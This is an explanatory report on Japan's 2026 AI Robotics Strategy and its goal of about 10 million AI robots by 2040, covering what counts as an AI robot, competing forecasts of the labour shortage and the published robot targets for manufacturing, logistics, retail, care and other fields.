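# Japan's target of 10 million AI robots by 2040 and the labour shortage behind it

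## What Japan announced and what counts as an AI robot

In 2026 the Japanese government set a target of introducing about 10 million AI robots in Japan by 2040. They are to work in 18 fields, including factories, warehouses, building sites, shops, care homes, farms, police work and defence. The government gives two main reasons. The first is a lasting shortage of workers, because Japan's population is shrinking and ageing. The second is that the world market for robots is growing in areas where Japanese makers have lost ground. Officials define an AI robot, roughly, as a machine that perceives its surroundings, decides what to do and acts on the decision by itself. The target appears in the country's AI Robotics Strategy, ＡＩロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議's *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (2026). The strategy comes from a liaison conference of senior officials from the ministries concerned, chaired by the Cabinet Secretariat,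 which supports the prime minister and cabinet.

### From the first outline to the announcement

Work on the strategy began in August 2025, when the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) brought together ten experts from universities, robot makers and start-ups. They met four times and published an outline on 8 October. A new expert council took over in January 2026. According to METI's slides for its first meeting, *AIロボティクス戦略検討会議 第１回事務局資料* (2026), the council drafts the strategy and a roadmap for each field. The liaison conference debates and decides on both, then reviews progress every year.

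Japan's goal for the size of its AI robot market became public before its goal for the number of robots. On 10 March the Council for Japan's Growth Strategy, which Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's cabinet had set up, discussed a draft plan for public and private investment in 17 strategic fields. Seisanzai Japan's *Japan targets JPY 20 trillion AI robot market by 2040* (2026) reported the JPY 20 trillion goal two days later.

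On 26 March the liaison conference adopted the first version of *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (2026), which covered 16 fields and contained no total for the number of robots. Officials admitted in it that they had drawn up the roadmap quickly, and they promised a revision that spring, in step with the investment plan. The revision, dated 27 May, added two fields (medicine, and restaurants and food manufacturing combined) and the figure of 10 million robots.

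The figure made news about five weeks later. On the morning of 30 June, Ryosei Akazawa, the minister for economy, trade and industry, announced at a press conference that METI would release the revised strategy that day. TechNews' *因應缺工 日本政府新目標* (2026), a Taiwanese report of 1 July, cites 30 June reports by the broadcaster NHK and the business daily Nikkei, among others. Most English-language coverage followed in the first week of July.

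So the two dates belong to different acts, an amendment by the liaison conference and a release by METI. The minister's wording fits this. In METI's English transcript, *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026), the strategy "upholds" the target, which suggests that the number had already been set. Akazawa gave no reason for the wait, but there are two plausible guesses. On the same morning, METI named the company Noetra and a national research institute as the developers of a Japanese AI model meant to serve robots, and it may have wanted to make both announcements together. The investment plan, to which the officials had tied their revision in March, was also still unfinished in June, and the government completed it in July.

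### The three goals

The first goal concerns industry. The liaison conference expects the world market for multi-purpose robots (explained below) to reach about 60 trillion yen by 2040. It wants Japan to win more than 30% of that market, worth 20 trillion yen, and so rank alongside the United States and China. At 150 yen to the dollar, the rate in METI's January slides, that is about $133 billion of a $400 billion market. METI took this bold forecast from the consultancy McKinsey. According to the same slides, the world market in 2022 was 0.8 trillion yen for industrial robots and 2.8 trillion yen for service robots. The 2040 forecast is almost 17 times the two combined, and METI expects rapid growth to start only around 2030.

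The second goal is the 10 million robots, which officials link to the first through data. Robots at work produce recordings of real tasks, and their users learn how to run them. Developers can use both the recordings and the users' experience to improve the AI, which makes the robots cheaper and more useful, so more customers buy them. Officials also want to break a deadlock in which makers will not invest in mass production because they see too little demand, and demand stays low because prices are too high without mass production. A public target, with support behind it, is meant to give makers a reason to start mass production before demand appears.

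The second goal, as worded, does not require the robots to be Japanese. The strategy as a whole favours domestic supply, but an imported robot in a Japanese warehouse would count towards the 10 million and not towards the 30%. Japan could therefore reach 10 million robots and still fall far short of the 30%.

The third goal is broader and has no numerical target. Japan wants an economy that can keep growing while its population falls. This includes maintaining essential services where the work is heavy or dangerous and staff are scarce, such as logistics, construction, care, waste disposal and disaster response. It also includes higher productivity and better energy management in factories and supply chains. The goal covers economic security too, because officials expect robots to become part of the national workforce and do not want that workforce to depend on a few foreign suppliers for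 its software and parts.

The government plans to reach the 10 million total by meeting a separate target in each of the 18 fields, according to a one-page summary, Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*. Those targets are in the strategy's annex, ＡＩロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議's *各分野別のＡＩロボティクス実装ロードマップ* (2026). According to a note in the annex, officials calculated them on the assumption that they could make full use of all the policy resources required. The annex of 27 May also lists the roadmaps for medicine and food as still to come, so the government announced the total before it had published plans for those two fields.

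### Industrial, service and multi-purpose robots

METI uses a 2006 definition of a robot as an intelligent machine system with sensors, a control system and a drive system. The definition is broad, and the strategy depends on finer distinctions.

A typical industrial robot is a factory arm, such as one that welds car bodies. An engineer guides the arm through the weld once and stores the positions, which the arm then repeats. This method, called teaching playback, is precise and reliable. But the engineer has to plan the whole process beforehand and build fixtures that hold each part exactly in place, and the arm works poorly if anything changes. The liaison conference regards this cost and rigidity as a main reason robots have spread so little outside manufacturing.

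A service robot works outside manufacturing, like the wheeled machines that carry dishes to restaurant tables. The term is based on where the robot works, so a buyer can infer little from it about what the robot can do. Many service robots are limited to as narrow a range of tasks as the welding arm.

The strategy describes multi-purpose robots as autonomous machines on two legs, four legs or a wheeled base, often with arms, that can adapt to varied tasks and places, indoors or out. The category includes humanoids and mobile manipulators, which are arms mounted on moving bases. METI's slides give the R1 from the Chinese firm Unitree, priced at $5,900, as an example of a humanoid. METI argues that hotels, small workshops and supermarkets each need small numbers of robots for different jobs. Designing a separate robot for each job would take too long and cost too much, but one adaptable machine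 could in principle serve them all.

Physical AI would make this adaptation possible. It takes in images, sound and other sensor readings, estimates the situation, and produces movement, whereas a language model takes in and produces text. To restock drinks in a shop, one of the early tasks in the roadmap, a robot has to find the gap on an untidy shelf (recognition), choose which bottle goes there and in what order to move (planning), and grip a slippery bottle and set it down (action). A robot arm that repeats taught movements could do this only if every bottle always stood in the same place. In a real shop, products and shelf plans change often, so the roadmap lists both kinds of change among the problems that developers have yet to solve.

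### What the target includes and leaves out

The strategy is "centred on" multi-purpose robots. Officials count self-driving cars, drones and other unmanned aircraft as AI robotics in a wide sense, but the strategy does not deal with them directly because their markets, technology and rules differ too much. The outline of October 2025 had included self-driving cars and drones. Housework and personal services are also not among the 18 fields, though officials hope robots will later spread to them.

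It is unclear whether drones would count toward the 10 million. The roadmap's pages on infrastructure maintenance refer to AI robots "including drones" that already inspect some sites, and its pages on building work describe future uses of drones for measurement and inspection.

Some press reports made a plainer mistake and described the target as humanoids. Tom's Guide's *Japan plans to deploy 10 million robots by 2040* described a plan for a vast number of humanoid robots, and the copy of the article on ChinaTechNews.com, *Japan plans to deploy 10 million robots by 2040* (2026), gives the goal as "approximately 10 million humanoid robots". Akazawa spoke only of robots, and the strategy names humanoids as one type among several. The error may come from METI's description of the 60 trillion yen market as one of multi-purpose robots with humanoids at the centre. However, the first tasks on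 the roadmap are patrolling and moving things about, and many of them don't require legs. Officials say wheeled robots are already common on simple ground, while legged robots still have trouble walking steadily even there, so the robots of the next few years will probably have wheels.

It is less clear whether an old machine with new AI counts. For example, a factory might add cameras and software to 100 welding arms so that they find the seam by themselves. Under the definition of a multi-purpose robot, the arms probably would not count, because they still only weld and cannot leave their places. A footnote in the roadmap also suggests this, since it mentions existing machines combined with AI only as another possible direction of development, together with robots for conversation.

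The target counts "AI robots", a term the strategy does not define separately and the October outline used simply for robots equipped with AI. METI's January chart of the field includes next-generation factory robots alongside humanoids. The roadmap's pages on manufacturing describe future machine tools with AI that choose their own cutting conditions, and its pages on construction include automated machinery that digs and loads. If the term is read broadly, software upgrades to existing machines could supply part of the 10 million. That might be good for productivity, but it would differ from what the headlines described.

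### Robots installed or robots at work

The largest ambiguity is in the strategy's word *dōnyū*, "introduce". The roadmap gives "introduction targets" for 2030 and 2040, which could mean either the stock (the number of robots at work at a given moment) or cumulative installations (the number put into service up to that moment, including those since scrapped).

Suppose a warehouse buys ten robots every year and each lasts three years. After three years it has installed 30, and all 30 are running. After six years it has installed 60, but it has scrapped the first 30, so only 30 are running. The cumulative total keeps rising as long as the warehouse keeps buying, but the amount of work the robots do stops growing after the third year.

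The number of robots installed by 2040 could be much larger than the number still running. If Japan installed 10 million robots at an even rate over the 14 years from 2027 to 2040, it would install about 714,000 a year. If each robot lasted eight years (an assumption, since the strategy gives no working life), about 5.7 million would still be running at the end of 2040. To have 10 million running by then, Japan would have to install 1.25 million a year from 2033 to 2040.

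Installations are unlikely to be equal each year, though, which narrows the gap between the cumulative total and the number of robots still in use. A draft action plan that the government presented on 8 December 2026 calls for 350,000 AI robots by 2030, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Eyes Deploying 350,000 AI Robots by 2030* (2026). Reaching 10 million ten years later would require the cumulative total to grow by about 40% a year, so most of the robots in 2040 would be fairly new. If robots last eight years, only the 680,000 or so installed by the end of 2032 would be gone, leaving 9.3 million. If they last five years, 8.1 million would remain. The distinction matters most if robots wear out quickly or if sales level off before 2040. After 2040 it matters more each year, because a growing share of sales replaces old machines.

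Journalists have read the target in different ways. The Star's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) describes 10 million robots "operating" by 2040, which means the number in use that year. TechRadar's *Japan reveals new Noetra plan* describes 10 million "additional" robots, which suggests a count of new installations on top of the robots Japan already has. The Japanese wording favours a cumulative count, since introducing something by a certain year means adding it up until then. But the aim of relieving the labour shortage favours counting the robots in use, because scrapped robots can't do the work of missing workers. Replacements do, however, contribute as much as first purchases to the goal of selling 20 trillion yen's worth of robots.

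The liaison conference has agreed to track progress against the numerical targets and to review the strategy every year. It must choose one of the two counts to track progress, and the first review would be a natural place to announce its choice.

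## How large Japan's labour shortage is expected to be

The labour shortage is a main reason for the robot target, but the liaison conference gave no figure for the shortage in the main text of the strategy. Forecasts for 2040 range from almost no national shortage to one of 11 million workers. They differ mainly because forecasters make different assumptions about productivity and how many people will work.

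### Population and employment today

Japan had 122.68 million people on 1 August 2026, 590,000 fewer than a year earlier, according to the Statistics Bureau's *人口推計* (2026). Nippon.com's *Japan Census Highlights Accelerating Population Decline* (2026) reports that the population shrank by 2.5% between the 2020 and 2025 censuses, compared with 0.7% in the previous five years.

Deaths in Japan outnumber births by more than two to one. For 2024, the interior ministry's *住民基本台帳に基づく人口、人口動態及び世帯数のポイント* (2025) lists 1,599,850 deaths of Japanese nationals and 687,689 births, the fewest births since the count began in fiscal 1979. Births fell again in 2025, for the tenth year in a row, according to AFP's *Japan population sees record five-year drop* (2026). Immigration offsets part of the loss. In 2025 the number of Japanese nationals fell by 917,000 while the number of foreign residents rose by 354,000,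 according to Xinhua's *Population of Japanese nationals falls below 120 mln for 1st time* (2026).

The population's age structure matters more to the labour market than its total size. Japan's working-age population, usually defined as people aged 15 to 64, was 73.29 million in March 2026, down 265,000 from a year earlier. The number of people aged 65 and over hardly changed, at 36.2 million, but the number aged 75 and over grew by 479,000. People of that age seldom work and often need help from those who do.

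The National Institute of Population and Social Security Research published the standard official projection in 2023. Its middle variant, reproduced in the health ministry's *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026), puts Japan's 2040 population at 112.84 million, with 62.13 million people aged 15 to 64 and 39.28 million aged 65 or over. To match that projection, the working-age population would have to shrink by about 760,000 a year, nearly three times as fast as now. One reason to expect a faster decline is that the large generation born in the early 1970s will turn 65 in the second half of the 2030s.

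Today's low birth rate has almost no effect on the 2040 figure, because a child born in 2026 will be only 14 by then. The figure can still change with how many working-age people live in Japan and how many of them work.

### Why employment has held up

So far, employment has not fallen with the working-age population, which shrank by about a million between 2021 and 2025, according to the OECD series in FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* (2026). The Labour Force Survey for January 2026 recorded the first year-on-year fall in employment in 42 months, and it was only 30,000. The June survey recorded a rise of 170,000 from a year earlier, and the July survey recorded no change, with 68.5 million people in work.

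This is because a larger share of people work. In July, 80.5% of people aged 15 to 64 had a job, or about 59 million people. Another 9.43 million workers are 65 or older, according to News On Japan's *Japan's Elderly Population Hits Record 29.6%*, and together the two groups make up nearly all of the 68.5 million. Raising the employment rate below 65 by one percentage point would add about 730,000 workers, while the yearly loss of 265,000 working-age people removes only about 210,000. A modest rise in participation can therefore hide the effect of several years of population decline.

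Much of the rise in employment among people under 65 came from women. The number of people aged 65 and over in work has risen for 22 years in a row, and 26% of that age group now have a job.

Rising participation has less room to keep offsetting population decline. The employment rate among people under 65 rose by only 0.1 percentage points in the year to July, enough to replace about a third of the workers lost to the decline. About 14 million people of working age have no job, but they include students, people who are ill and people who look after relatives. If the official projection is right, the yearly loss that rising participation has to offset will roughly triple.

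### How forecasters calculate a labour gap

Forecasters first project the economy's output in the target year. They divide it by productivity (output per worker) to get labour demand, the number of workers the economy will need. To estimate labour supply, they multiply the projected population in each age group by the share expected to work. The labour gap is demand minus supply.

A rough calculation from Japan's own figures gives a shortage of about 8.3 million workers in 2040, though the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If output and productivity both grow by 1% a year until then, the economy will need 68.5 million workers, the same number as in July 2026. If 80.5% of people under 65 and 26% of older people still work, the official population projection yields about 60.2 million workers.

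If productivity instead grows by 1.5% a year and nothing else changes, demand falls to 63.9 million workers and the gap to 3.7 million. If participation also rises, so that about 63 million people are available (the figure METI uses), the gap falls to less than a million. None of these growth rates is extreme, and the population is the same in all three scenarios.

The projected gap measures how much adjustment the forecast leaves out, rather than how many jobs will be vacant in 2040. An economy cannot produce goods with workers it does not have, so by then companies will have bought machines or raised pay, for instance, and some bus routes and shops will have closed.

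### Forecasts from zero to 11 million

The best-known large estimate comes from Recruit Works Institute (2023), a research arm of the staffing company Recruit. It projected a shortage of 3.4 million workers in 2030 and 11 million in 2040, when the country would lack 24.2% of the drivers, 25.3% of the care workers and 22% of the construction workers it needs.

The project's leader, Shoto Furuya, told Recruit College Management (2023) that demand for labour will hold up even as the total population declines, because older people depend most on deliveries, care, shops and similar services, and their number will not fall. Meanwhile, the working-age population will shrink by 11 million. Recruit Works Institute's *未来予測2040* focuses less on companies' hiring problems than on whether Japan can supply the labour that daily life requires. The English edition, *Future Predictions 2040 in Japan*, presents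 the simulation as what would happen "if we leave things as they are now".

The Nomura Research Institute, a consultancy, has its own estimate of the shortage in 2040, which is also about 11 million workers. Matsuoka and Hayakawa (2026), in *人的資本経営に求められる労働需給将来推計*, present it to companies as a basis for planning, and expect the worst shortages in essential services and outside the big cities. The agreement between the two institutes is weaker confirmation than it looks, because anyone who holds demand roughly steady and uses the official population projection will get a gap of many millions, as the rough calculation above did.

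METI expects no large overall labour shortage in 2040. It projects that the number of people in work will fall from 67.06 million in 2022 to 63.03 million in 2040, and that demand for workers will fall too. It expects AI, robots and a better-trained workforce together to save the equivalent of about 2 million workers. METI first published its estimate in 2025. *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）について* (2026) gives the revised figures, which a ministry panel settled on 5 March, and the June slides, *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について* (2026), give the fullest account.

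This balance rests on an optimistic view of the economy. METI assumes that domestic investment grows by 4% a year before adjusting for inflation and reaches 200 trillion yen in fiscal 2040, a goal set by government and business. Real output then grows by 1.7% a year and real productivity by 2.3%, so the economy needs a little less labour each year. The calculations use a model by the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry, which is attached to the ministry. According to Fukao (2025), in *AI・ロボット技術の進展と2040年産業構造の推計*, the model is distinctive in estimating in detail how AI and robots affect employment in each industry and occupation.

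METI's *2040年の産業構造・就業構造推計について* (2025) also includes a base case without active industrial policy, in which investment barely grows and the economy produces 607 trillion yen in 2040 instead of about 1,000 trillion. Real output would rise by only 0.1% a year and productivity by 1.2%, which implies that labour use would shrink faster than in the good case. A stagnant economy needs fewer workers, so weak growth can also make the labour gap small.

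METI takes its labour supply figures from the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (JILPT), a public research body that projects how many people of each age will work. METI chose a scenario with baseline growth and gradually rising participation, and the figures include foreign workers. The 63.03 million workers projected for 2040 would outnumber the entire population aged 15 to 64. To reach that number with no change in the employment rate below 65, one in three people aged 65 and over would have to work, compared with about one in four now. Alternatively, the rate below 65 could rise to 85% while the rate for older people stayed the same.

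An older official projection assumed no such rise. In 2019 a labour ministry study group projected that the workforce would be 20% smaller in 2040 than in 2017 if the economy did not grow and women and older people still had trouble finding jobs, as The Japan Times (2019) reported. METI's figure for 2040 is only 6% below the 2022 level. The start years differ, but most of the gap comes from assumptions about who works.

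Officials describe the target of 10 million robots as the sum of targets for separate fields, and nothing in the strategy indicates that the government chose it to match the projected shortage of 11 million workers. Comparing the two numbers would also be misleading, because the 11 million figure is based on Japan hardly adapting. METI's near-zero estimate is based on AI and robots having already taken over part of the work. It is the better guide to where shortages would remain, but subtracting the same robots from it would count their effect twice.

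### Too many office workers, too few hands-on workers

METI's national balance does not show the large imbalances between occupations. The table gives METI's figures in millions of people. "Hands-on workers" covers people in production, construction, personal services and similar jobs. "AI and robot specialists" would put the technology to use, and METI includes mechanical engineers and some kinds of IT engineer in this group.

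| Occupation | In work, 2022 | Demand, 2040 | Supply, 2040 | Supply minus demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 14.55 | 10.39 | 14.76 | +4.37 |
| Professionals | 12.88 | 18.67 | 16.86 | −1.81 |
| – AI and robot specialists | 2.36 | 7.82 | 4.43 | −3.39 |
| Hands-on workers | 36.37 | 32.83 | 30.23 | −2.60 |
| – production workers | 8.35 | 7.31 | 5.25 | −2.06 |
| – other hands-on workers | 28.03 | 25.52 | 24.98 | −0.54 |

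Demand for hands-on workers is expected to fall by 3.5 million between 2022 and 2040, but supply is expected to fall by more than 6 million, leaving a shortage. Demand for office workers is expected to drop by about 4 million because software can do much of their work, while the number of people looking for such jobs stays about the same. Japan would also have a similar mismatch in education, with 760,000 too many humanities graduates, 1.24 million too few science and engineering graduates, and 910,000 too few people from technical high schools.

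Manufacturing would account for most of the shortage of hands-on workers, at 2.56 million, and farming, forestry and fishing would lack another 1.1 million. Together these figures exceed the national shortage of 2.6 million because METI subtracts surpluses in some industries from shortages in others. But a surplus hotel worker in Tokyo could fill a job on a Hokkaido dairy farm only by moving there and learning the work.

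The surpluses include 260,000 hands-on workers in transport and postal services and 120,000 in hotels and restaurants, even though the government wants robots in logistics, hotels and restaurants, and Recruit Works expects a shortage of almost a quarter of all drivers. Part of the explanation may be that METI allowed for automation, so some of these workers would be surplus only because machines were doing some of the work. METI assumes, for example, that machines can take over 16% of the hours of workers who carry and move goods.

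The mismatch is made worse because the surplus workers and the unfilled jobs are largely in different regions. Tokyo and its three neighbouring prefectures would have a surplus of 1.93 million workers, most of them office workers. There would be shortages of 890,000 workers in the rest of the Kanto region around the capital, 530,000 in Tohoku in the north-east, 410,000 in Hokkaido and 310,000 in Kyushu. Hands-on workers would be especially scarce outside the capital.

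METI's estimate strengthens the case for robots that can do physical work, above all in factories and on farms outside the Tokyo area. AI that only handles text would do little for these employers and would add to the surplus of clerks. But the largest shortage in the table is of the people who would put AI and robots to work. Japan would need more than three times as many of them as it had in 2022, and professionals of this kind would be scarce in almost every region. A factory in Tohoku that cannot find machinists may also be unable to find an engineer to set up a robot instead.

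METI also sketched a case in which AI and robots advance faster. Demand for clerks would then fall to 6.8 million, compared with 10.4 million in the main estimate and 15.3 million without generative AI. Demand for workers who carry goods would fall from 2 million to 1.3 million, and for a group of health-care service workers from 610,000 to 520,000. METI based its automation rates partly on research from 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then, so the faster case may be more accurate, at least for office work. Japan would then have about 3.6 million more surplus clerks than in the main estimate, unless they found other work.

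### Would higher pay close the gap?

Employers already feel short of staff. The Bank of Japan regularly asks companies whether they have too many workers or too few. According to METI, the index from the December 2025 survey was at a record level, comparable to that of the boom around 1990. METI also says companies have been investing less than they planned, partly because of supply constraints. Unemployment was only 2.4% in July 2026.

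When a company says it cannot find staff, it usually means at the pay it offers. Economists speak of a shortage only at a given price. If a builder offers more, some people will leave other jobs to work there, others will return to work or put off retirement, and some customers will decide against a new garage because the price has gone up. On this view, part of the forecast shortage is due to low pay.

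METI's own figures partly support the objection. The ministry projects the number of workers in each occupation largely by extending past trends and present proportions, so it makes little allowance for a clerk who retrains as a machinist because machinists' pay has risen. If six in ten of the 4.37 million surplus office workers moved into hands-on jobs, the shortage in those jobs would disappear. In METI's favourable scenario, wages rise by 3.3% a year and productivity by 3.7%, both before adjusting for inflation, which does not suggest that employers are competing hard for scarce workers.

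One reply is that many employers cannot simply raise pay, because the state sets their prices. Care homes, the clearest case, earn most of their income from fees fixed under public long-term care insurance, so they cannot charge residents more to fund higher pay and must rely on the government for pay rises. According to the health ministry, the 2024 fee revision was meant to raise basic pay in care by 2.5% that year and 2% the next. The government then added an emergency subsidy of 10,000 yen a month per worker for half a year to keep staff from leaving for other jobs. The ministry says it wants care pay to compare well with pay in other occupations. The fees do hold pay down, as the reply claims, but the government also treats low pay as a reason why care workers leave, which supports the objection.

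Ageing limits what the government can do about this. Paying carers more means raising taxes, insurance contributions or charges, and fewer people will share the cost. Japan has about two people of working age for every person aged 65 or over, and by 2040 it will have about 1.6. Higher prices also do little to reduce demand for care, because a person who cannot get out of bed needs help whatever it costs.

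The other limit is the total number of people. With four in five working-age people already in jobs, a pay rise in one industry mostly draws workers away from another. A haulage company that pays more can hire builders as drivers, but then the building firm is short of workers. Higher pay could persuade more people over 65 to keep working, but METI is already counting on them.

The objection is therefore strongest against shortages in particular occupations, where surplus office workers could fill many of the gaps if pay and training were good enough. It is weaker against a nationwide shortage, and weakest in care. It is also a weak argument against robots, because raising pay to attract workers would make robots easier to justify. A machine that does 1,000 hours of a workshop's work a year saves 1.2 million yen if labour costs 1,200 yen an hour, and 1.8 million if it costs 1,800.

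## How the 10 million robots are divided among 18 fields

The government has published robot numbers for only seven of the 18 fields. They add up to 6.85 million robots by 2040, a little over two-thirds of the target. The table gives the numbers from the 27 May 2026 version of the implementation roadmap. Civil engineering and building are separate fields but share one number.

| Field | 2030 | 2040 | Share of 10 million |
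|---|---|---|---|
| Small-batch manufacturing | 160,000 | 2,210,000 | 22.1% |
| Logistics | 80,000 | 1,600,000 | 16.0% |
| Retail | 70,000 | 1,530,000 | 15.3% |
| Care | none given | 700,000 | 7.0% |
| Civil engineering and building | 30,000 | 620,000 | 6.2% |
| Security | 7,000 | 190,000 | 1.9% |
| Sum of published numbers | 347,000 | 6,850,000 | 68.5% |
| Not broken down | – | about 3,150,000 | 31.5% |

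Factories, warehouses and shops would together take more than half of the 10 million robots. The roadmap has pages on nine other fields but gives no number of robots for them: shipbuilding, infrastructure maintenance, hotels, farming, forestry, waste disposal, disaster response, police work and defence. The May version has no pages for restaurants and food manufacturing or for medicine.

These 11 fields would have to take the other 3.15 million robots, an average of about 290,000 each, which is 50% more than for the whole security industry. Some could hardly use that many. Shipbuilding and forestry are small industries, and officials expect demand for disaster and police robots to come mainly from fire services, police forces and the Self-Defense Forces. Most of the 3.15 million would probably have to go to farms, hotels, restaurants, food factories and hospitals.

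The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the Japanese wording of the target means "on the scale of 10 million", so a total of 9.6 million would also fit. Officials may also have unpublished figures, since the Cabinet Secretariat's summary mentions targets for all 18 fields. Without those figures, nobody outside the government can check the total.

The most surprising omission is farming, which has no target even though METI forecasts a large shortage of farm workers in 2040. Logistics has a target of 1.6 million robots, despite a forecast surplus of hands-on workers in transport. The published targets therefore do not follow the government's own forecast of where workers will be scarce. Feasibility may explain part of this, because a robot can cross a warehouse floor much more easily than a sloping orchard.

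### The milestone for 2030

The roadmap's figures for 2030 add up to 347,000 robots. The 350,000 in the government's draft action plan is probably that sum rounded up, although Jiji Press did not connect the two in *Japan Eyes Deploying 350,000 AI Robots by 2030*. The plan covers fiscal 2027 to 2031, and the cabinet is due to adopt it by the end of 2026.

If the two numbers are connected, the milestone leaves only about 3,000 robots for care and the 11 fields without numbers. That would be strangely few, since the roadmap's early tasks for farms alone include weeding, spraying, spreading fertiliser, feeding livestock and milking. Officials may have added up only the fields for which they had figures. In that case, Japan would pass 350,000 if every field went to plan, and could reach it even if some of the listed fields fell short.

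Manufacturing accounts for 46% of the robots in the published figures for 2030 and 32% in those for 2040. The number of robots in manufacturing would grow about 14-fold over the decade, while the numbers in logistics, retail and construction would each grow 20-fold or a little more. Officials evidently expect factories to adopt robots earlier and other workplaces to catch up in the 2030s.

### How officials arrived at the numbers

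The May revision of the roadmap added both the total and the numbers for each field, which were not in the March version. The liaison conference met for half an hour on the day it amended the roadmap.

METI planned from the start to estimate robot numbers. Its January slides describe three steps. Officials would first ask the ministries and experts for each field which tasks had a market. They would then compare those needs with what robot makers thought would be feasible and when. Finally, they would draft a roadmap with aims, a development policy and a rough count of robots. The strategy adds that officials analysed potential demand in each field qualitatively and quantitatively, but neither document gives the calculation.

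Figures as specific as 2.21 million and 1.53 million look like the results of a formula, perhaps one based on hours of work or on a fixed number of robots per workplace. If a shop has 20 hours of suitable work a day and a robot can do 10 hours' worth, a formula based on hours would give the shop two robots. If developers then doubled the robot's speed, the shop would need only one, and the target ought to fall. With a fixed number of robots per shop, faster robots would not change the count. A shortfall against the target could therefore mean that robots had not spread as widely as officials expected, or that each one did more work than they expected.

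The numbers also depend on officials getting all the policy resources they need, and the roadmap does not give the cost of those resources. The figures are closer to what Japan might achieve with enough support than to a forecast of what companies will buy. If the finance ministry provided less money than the robot planners wanted, the planners could say that the condition had not been met.

### Patrolling and carrying before finger work

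METI's experts proposed choosing fields and tasks by how far robots would ease labour shortages and raise productivity, and by how feasible the work is for robots. A task is more feasible if the surroundings stay the same, the steps are simple and the robot can try again after a mistake, as it can after dropping a cardboard box but not a tray of soup.

Officials chose 16 fields and then added two more, even though they argued that robot developers should concentrate their limited resources. At the expert council's February meeting, a member named Asai, who spoke about farming, asked whether the strategy was meant to pick priorities or cover everything. According to METI's minutes, officials replied that the state would not pay for robots in every field and that, in principle, robots should spread without state support. The roadmap narrows the tasks much more than the fields.

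Until about 2030, the plan concentrates on robots that patrol and inspect, or that lift, carry or line up objects. These tasks mainly require abilities that officials compare to human arms and legs, along with simple recognition and planning. Officials chose work that is useful even if the robot is slow and somewhat clumsy.

Finger work, such as pinching, kneading and assembling, is to follow after about 2030. In these tasks, objects vary in shape and position, exceptions are common, and both speed and quality matter. Existing robots can do some of this work if engineers design a special hand and program every movement, but that usually costs too much. The AI robots now in development mostly grip and release things, and most of their tasks allow a second attempt.

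Officials selected eight early tasks that many fields share. "Partly outdoors" covers places such as an unfinished building.

| Early task | Examples in the roadmap |
|---|---|
| Inspection outdoors or partly outdoors | Watching car parks, checking bridges, weeding fields |
| Inspection indoors | Patrolling buildings, recording data in care homes |
| Carrying outdoors or partly outdoors | Moving materials on building sites, feeding livestock, delivering parcels |
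| Carrying indoors | Moving parts around factories, taking supplies around hotels, milking cows |
| Cleaning | Shop floors, barns, building sites |
| Loading and stacking | Loading lorries, stacking boxes on pallets |
| Handling | Picking boxes, restocking drinks, digging and levelling earth |
| Welding, painting and machining | Welding in factories, simpler painting in shipyards |

Some of these entries look odd because officials grouped the jobs by the technology each job needs. Weeding is listed under inspection because a weeding robot, like a robot guard, has to find its way over uneven ground and recognise what it sees.

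The grouping is meant to let developers reuse solutions from one field in others, so that they do not have to start again for every customer. Indoor carrying begins in factories and warehouses, where a robot has to plan a route, avoid people and work without detailed teaching. A hotel robot needs the same abilities and also has to use lifts and withstand water and dirt. In a care home, the robot must also give way to frail residents and set a meal down on a table.

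Several council members doubted the division into early and late tasks. Tasaka, who spoke about logistics, said it did not match reality and that officials should judge each task by how mature the technology was. Picking goods from a loose pile, for example, falls between moving things and finger work. Kawaharazuka pointed out that planning a route can look simple and still require advanced understanding. Jin Tomioka, who heads the robot start-up Telexistence, thought officials had put two retail tasks in the wrong order. He expected cooking to be fairly easy once robots could grip well enough, but said work at the till faced non-technical obstacles.

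Officials seem to have listened to Tomioka, since the roadmap puts cooking before till work. They changed the list again between March and May, moving machining and the finishing of parts from manufacturing's long-term problems to the eighth early task. The boundary between early tasks and long-term problems is therefore provisional and may keep moving as AI improves.

Even in patrolling, an early task, robots are far from replacing security guards. They already patrol some buildings, but Hashimoto, a council member who spoke for the field, described them as little more than moving cameras. They cannot check toilets for suspicious people, try door handles or smell smoke. The roadmap's three security tasks are watching car parks and similar places, controlling entry and patrolling. These early tasks leave out directing traffic, a particular danger according to METI's April slides, which put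 deaths at work in the security industry at about 30 a year.

### Factories that make small batches

The largest share, 2.21 million robots, is for factories that make many different products in small quantities. Mass production, where a robot can repeat one weld for years, is a separate market, and Japanese industry has already automated much of it. In small-batch factories, robots are to start with carrying parts between processes, welding and painting, then move on to feeding parts into machines, finishing and goods handling. Assembly and changeovers, in which workers refit a machine for the next product, require dexterous fingers and are left for the 2030s.

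The roadmap names the cost of change as the main obstacle. For example, a welder at a workshop might finish an order for 30 metal brackets in an afternoon, while an engineer might need a day just to teach a robot the welds and build a fixture to hold the parts. If the next order is for a different bracket, the engineer has to start again. The owner may also have to rearrange the workshop and connect the robot to machines from other makers. Small suppliers face constant pressure to deliver good parts cheaply and quickly, and many have nobody who can program or maintain a robot.

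AI could remove much of the work of teaching robots. METI's January slides mention a view that robot foundation models, large AI models adaptable to particular robots and jobs, have cut teaching time from weeks to minutes. If that holds in ordinary workshops, automating a batch of 30 brackets could become worthwhile. But space would still be a problem. Baba, who attended the February meeting in place of a member from the car-parts maker Denso, said that small factories are cramped and people work close to the machines. Serizawa, a member, added that many workers do jobs in several places, so a robot often has to move between them to repay its cost.

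The target is roughly one robot for every four production workers Japan had in 2022. METI expects fewer workers to be available in 2040, which would raise the ratio to about two robots for every five workers.

The target for robot numbers conflicts slightly with the roadmap's aim of developing adaptable robots that can assemble different products, partly so that a factory needs fewer robots. A workshop that replaced three single-purpose machines with one multi-purpose robot would serve this aim but add only one robot to the count.

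### Warehouses and deliveries

The target for logistics is 80,000 robots in 2030 and 1.6 million in 2040. The first tasks in warehouses are carrying goods, picking whole boxes, stacking them on pallets and loading lorries. Picking single items comes next, at first from a small range of products. Picking from a wide range comes later, as does packing. Delivery is also among the early tasks, but delivery to the door through unpredictable traffic and crowds remains a long-term problem.

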